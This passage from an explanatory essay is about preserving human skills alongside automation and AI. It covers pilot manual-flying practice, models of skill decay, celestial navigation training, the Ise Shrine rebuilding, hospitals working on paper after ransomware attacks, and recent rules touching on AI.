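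American rules therefore require airlines to train pilots in hand-flown departures and arrivals, recovery from a stall, and flight with unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that preceded the Air France disaster. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, lists these requirements and adds non-binding advice. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, when the captain judges conditions suitable. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

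The FAA also points out that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the exercises may not show how skilled they are. It suggests surprising them, for example with a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, autothrust or help from controllers.

The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also only advice, tells airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. It reports that policies vary greatly across Europe. Some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

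### Why pilots avoid practice they are allowed

Pilots do not always practise manual flying even when their airline permits it. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), by the airlines' trade association, describes a survey of 5,650 pilots. Only 36 per cent of those who answered the question said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. The figure was 57 per cent in Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. Asked about approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 53 per cent said they never flew them.

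The reasons pilots gave most often for leaving the automation on were bad weather, poor visibility, heavy traffic and fatigue, which are all sensible. Others were afraid of their managers. One wrote that the airline "allows but does not support" manual flying, and others said that airlines used flight data to punish pilots. Only 4 per cent of respondents were based in North America, so the sample was not representative and the percentages may not hold for pilots in general. But the comments explain how pilots can get hardly any practice at an airline with a good written policy on manual flying.

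EASA's advice could add to this fear, because it asks airlines to check their flight data for changes in precision as pilots practise. IATA recommends monitoring without punishment. An airline might also let pilots declare a practice approach in advance, and send the data to the training department without their names.

The international pilots' federation says pilots must be able to practise manual flying with passengers on board, while European opponents cite airlines' own flight data against it, FlightGlobal reports. Simulators avoid the risk, but Sunjoo Advani, whose company surveyed airlines about manual flying, told Halldale that they are very forgiving and lack the fatigue and surprises of real flights. Practice on real flights is also limited, because pilots sensibly choose calm days for it and the automation may fail in a storm. Airlines need simulators to train pilots for dangerous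 situations and real flights to build their confidence.

### How often to practise

The right interval depends on how quickly people lose the skill. Suppose tests show that after a year without use people retain 70 per cent of it, and the employer wants them never to fall below 80 per cent. If skill decays exponentially, it falls by the same proportion in every month without practice. After $t$ months, the share remaining is

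$$R(t) = 0.7^{\,t/12}$$

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the longest safe gap between sessions:

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.7} \approx 7.5 \text{ months}$$

Real skills depart from this exponential curve in several ways. Forgetting is often faster at first and slower later. A curve of the form $(1+t)^{-0.139}$, with $t$ in months, also gives 70 per cent after a year, but it reaches 80 per cent after four months. An employer who tested people only at the end of the year couldn't tell which curve was right. A test after three months would help, because the exponential curve predicts 91 per cent and the other predicts 82.

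A practice session may not restore the whole skill. If it restores people to only 95 per cent of their original level, the exponential interval shrinks to under six months. But repeated practice tends to make a skill last longer, so an employer may be able to lengthen the interval later.

People also lose skills at different rates. Someone who retains 60 per cent after a year needs practice about every five months, while someone who retains 80 per cent can wait the full year. If an employer sets the interval for the average person, many others will fall below the standard before their next session. The studies of pilots suggest that parts of a skill also fade at different rates, so employers should base the schedule on the part that fades fastest.

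In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) applies the exponential model to airline pilots. Leonidov assumes that mental skills fall by half in four months, so pilots would have to practise every 1.3 months to stay above 80 per cent. But the article also gives the four-month loss as 30 per cent, which would allow about two and a half months between practice sessions. Leonidov attributes the 30 per cent figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested their pilots only once and so could not have measured a decline over time.

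Leonidov recommends basic simulator sessions every three months because airlines could hardly manage them more often. By the article's figures, mental skills would have fallen to 59 per cent by then, so Leonidov adds classroom exercises and practice on ordinary flights. The programme may be sensible, but the formula does not justify the three-month interval. An airline would do better to test its own pilots after two or three different gaps in practice and base its schedule on the results.

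### Protected training posts: navigating by the stars

Practice for existing experts does not train anyone to replace them when they retire. To train successors, an organisation needs posts in which newcomers learn the skill even though a machine could do the work.

The number of posts can be small. Suppose a laboratory needs six people who can do a task by hand, training takes ten years, and each trained person stays for 25 years (these figures are invented). The laboratory has to take on a trainee about every four years and will have two or three in training at any time. If a third of trainees leave before they finish, it has to take one on about every three years.

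These posts are easy to cut because nobody notices the loss for years. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars) because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellite signals.

The US Merchant Marine Academy had taught celestial navigation throughout because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam. Dropping the course to save money would therefore have been much harder there. A licensing requirement can protect a skill better than a line in a training budget can, though it can also preserve an obsolete one.

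The gap also shows why it helps if several institutions teach the same skill. When one stops, the others still have teachers and course materials, so the one that stopped can start again without rebuilding anything from records.

A skill can weaken even while a course in it is still taught. An officer who once worked through the calculations in a classroom may not be able to take a sighting from a rolling deck, especially if the ship's satellite receiver has worked every day since. Newcomers also have to use the skill after the course, and somebody has to check that they can still do it.

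### Low-rate production: the Ise Shrine

Continuing to make a product is usually the most expensive way to preserve the skills behind it, but it protects nearly every step in passing them on. Experts stay in practice, newcomers work beside them, and people find gaps in the records while someone can still fill them.

For about thirteen centuries, carpenters at the Ise Shrine in central Japan have built new copies of its main wooden buildings on a neighbouring plot roughly every 20 years, and the old ones are dismantled. Craftsmen also remake the shrine's textiles, swords and other treasures. The last rebuilding finished in 2013 and cost more than 50 billion yen, and the next is due in 2033. The 20-year interval means that a carpenter who helps as a novice at 20 can do skilled work at 40 and supervise at 60.

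A 20-year interval works for passing a skill between generations, but it is far too long to keep an individual in practice. Preparations for each rebuilding take about eight years, leaving a gap of about twelve. Someone who lost 30 per cent of their remaining skill each year would have only about 1 per cent left by the end of that gap. The carpenters stay in practice by doing similar work elsewhere. Workers at a factory that made one batch of a unique material every 20 years would have no similar work to do between batches.

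The tradition has also lapsed once, when civil wars in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years before people resumed it. This was longer than the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might be enough to uninvent nuclear weapons. But it is weak evidence against their view, because Japanese carpenters kept building other shrines and temples during the break.

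Small-scale production does not preserve the skills needed for large-scale production. Los Alamos had made prototype pits for nuclear tests before 1992, so it knew how to work plutonium when it took over from Rocky Flats, but it lacked industrial experience. Putnam writes that people in its research culture did not understand the rigour that quality manufacturing needs, and that staff normally ran equipment until it broke. An organisation that may one day need high output should therefore maintain its small production line and check quality as a factory would, and occasionally try a faster rate.

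### How to test doing without

None of these methods proves that people can work without the machine. The direct test is to take it away for a while and watch how well they do the work.

A hospital that wants to test whether its radiologists can work without AI could start with old scans whose outcomes are known, so that mistakes harm nobody. It should time each reading, because a doctor who matches the AI's accuracy but takes four times as long will still keep patients waiting. It should also count dangerous errors separately from minor ones. If that goes well, the hospital can turn the AI off for one team on a live shift. A second team should keep running the AI where the first team can't see its results, and step in if the AI flags something urgent.

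The test should last long enough for delays to build up. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 samples a day and can process only 600 by hand. In a one-hour drill it would fall only slightly behind, but after ten days it would have 4,000 samples waiting. If it could then process 1,200 a day with the system back on, it would need another 20 days to catch up.

The hospital should also compare people who trained before the system arrived with people who trained after it. The first group will be older and more experienced, so the fairest comparison is between those who finished training in the two years before the change and those who finished in the two years after it. If only the newer group fails, they may never have learned the skill. If both groups fail, the older group may have lost it, or the forms and equipment for working by hand may be inadequate.

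As with pilots, the hospital should choose participants at random and let those who fail try again after a day or two of practice.

### When hospitals went back to paper

Ransomware attacks have been a harsher test of how hospitals work without computers. Criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money, and staff have to work on paper, sometimes for weeks.

In June 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for several London hospitals, forced staff to do by hand much of what its software had done. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. One of them, King's College Hospital, later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

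American data suggest that such harm is not limited to one case. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay studied attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and found that the hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, about four in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began died, compared with the usual three. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

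These figures measure the harm of losing the computers, and only some of that harm can be due to lost skill. Doctors who write good notes on paper still can't see a patient's allergies if the list is on a locked server. A failure of diagnostic AI alone would be milder in this respect, because the scans and records would still be available.

Working on paper also causes mistakes. After a cyberattack on the American hospital chain Ascension in 2024, a nurse told KFF Health News of nearly giving a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing. But a near miss like this doesn't show whether the nurse had lost a skill or the form was badly designed.

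Many younger staff have never used paper records at work, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how they and their older colleagues coped during these ransomware attacks. Researchers could still make one fairly easily, because paper charts carry signatures and hospitals know when each person trained. They could count missing doses, illegible orders and late results for both groups, adjusting for the kinds of patient they treated. It is reasonable to expect that newcomers cope worse with paper, but the evidence from the attacks does not establish this.

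### What has been adopted for AI

Several rules from 2025 and 2026 affect how people work with AI, but most were not written to preserve skill. From February 2025 the EU's AI Act required organisations that use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. Staff can meet that standard without being able to do the work without AI. Since January 2025 California has required a qualified health professional, rather than AI alone, to make the decision when an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The rule keeps people involved, but a doctor who approves whatever the software recommends gets little practice in judging cases.

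Professional exams come closer to testing what people can do unaided. ACCA, an international accountancy body, stopped most remote exams in March 2026 because technology had made cheating too hard to prevent. Candidates now usually take their exams under supervision. ACCA's aim was to ensure honest results rather than to preserve skills, but the change makes it harder to qualify by having an AI answer the questions.

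Employers' measures are mostly voluntary. In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, while many firms were hiring fewer juniors. This could protect the supply of future experts if the new recruits get work they can learn from. But IBM can reverse the decision at any time, as the Naval Academy did with its course.

These measures mostly concern who makes a decision or who enters a profession. They do not require experienced people to show that they can still work without AI. American airline pilots, by contrast, must show in regular simulator checks that they can fly by hand. A hospital could introduce a similar check without waiting for a regulator, by having each radiologist read a set of old scans once a year with the AI off.
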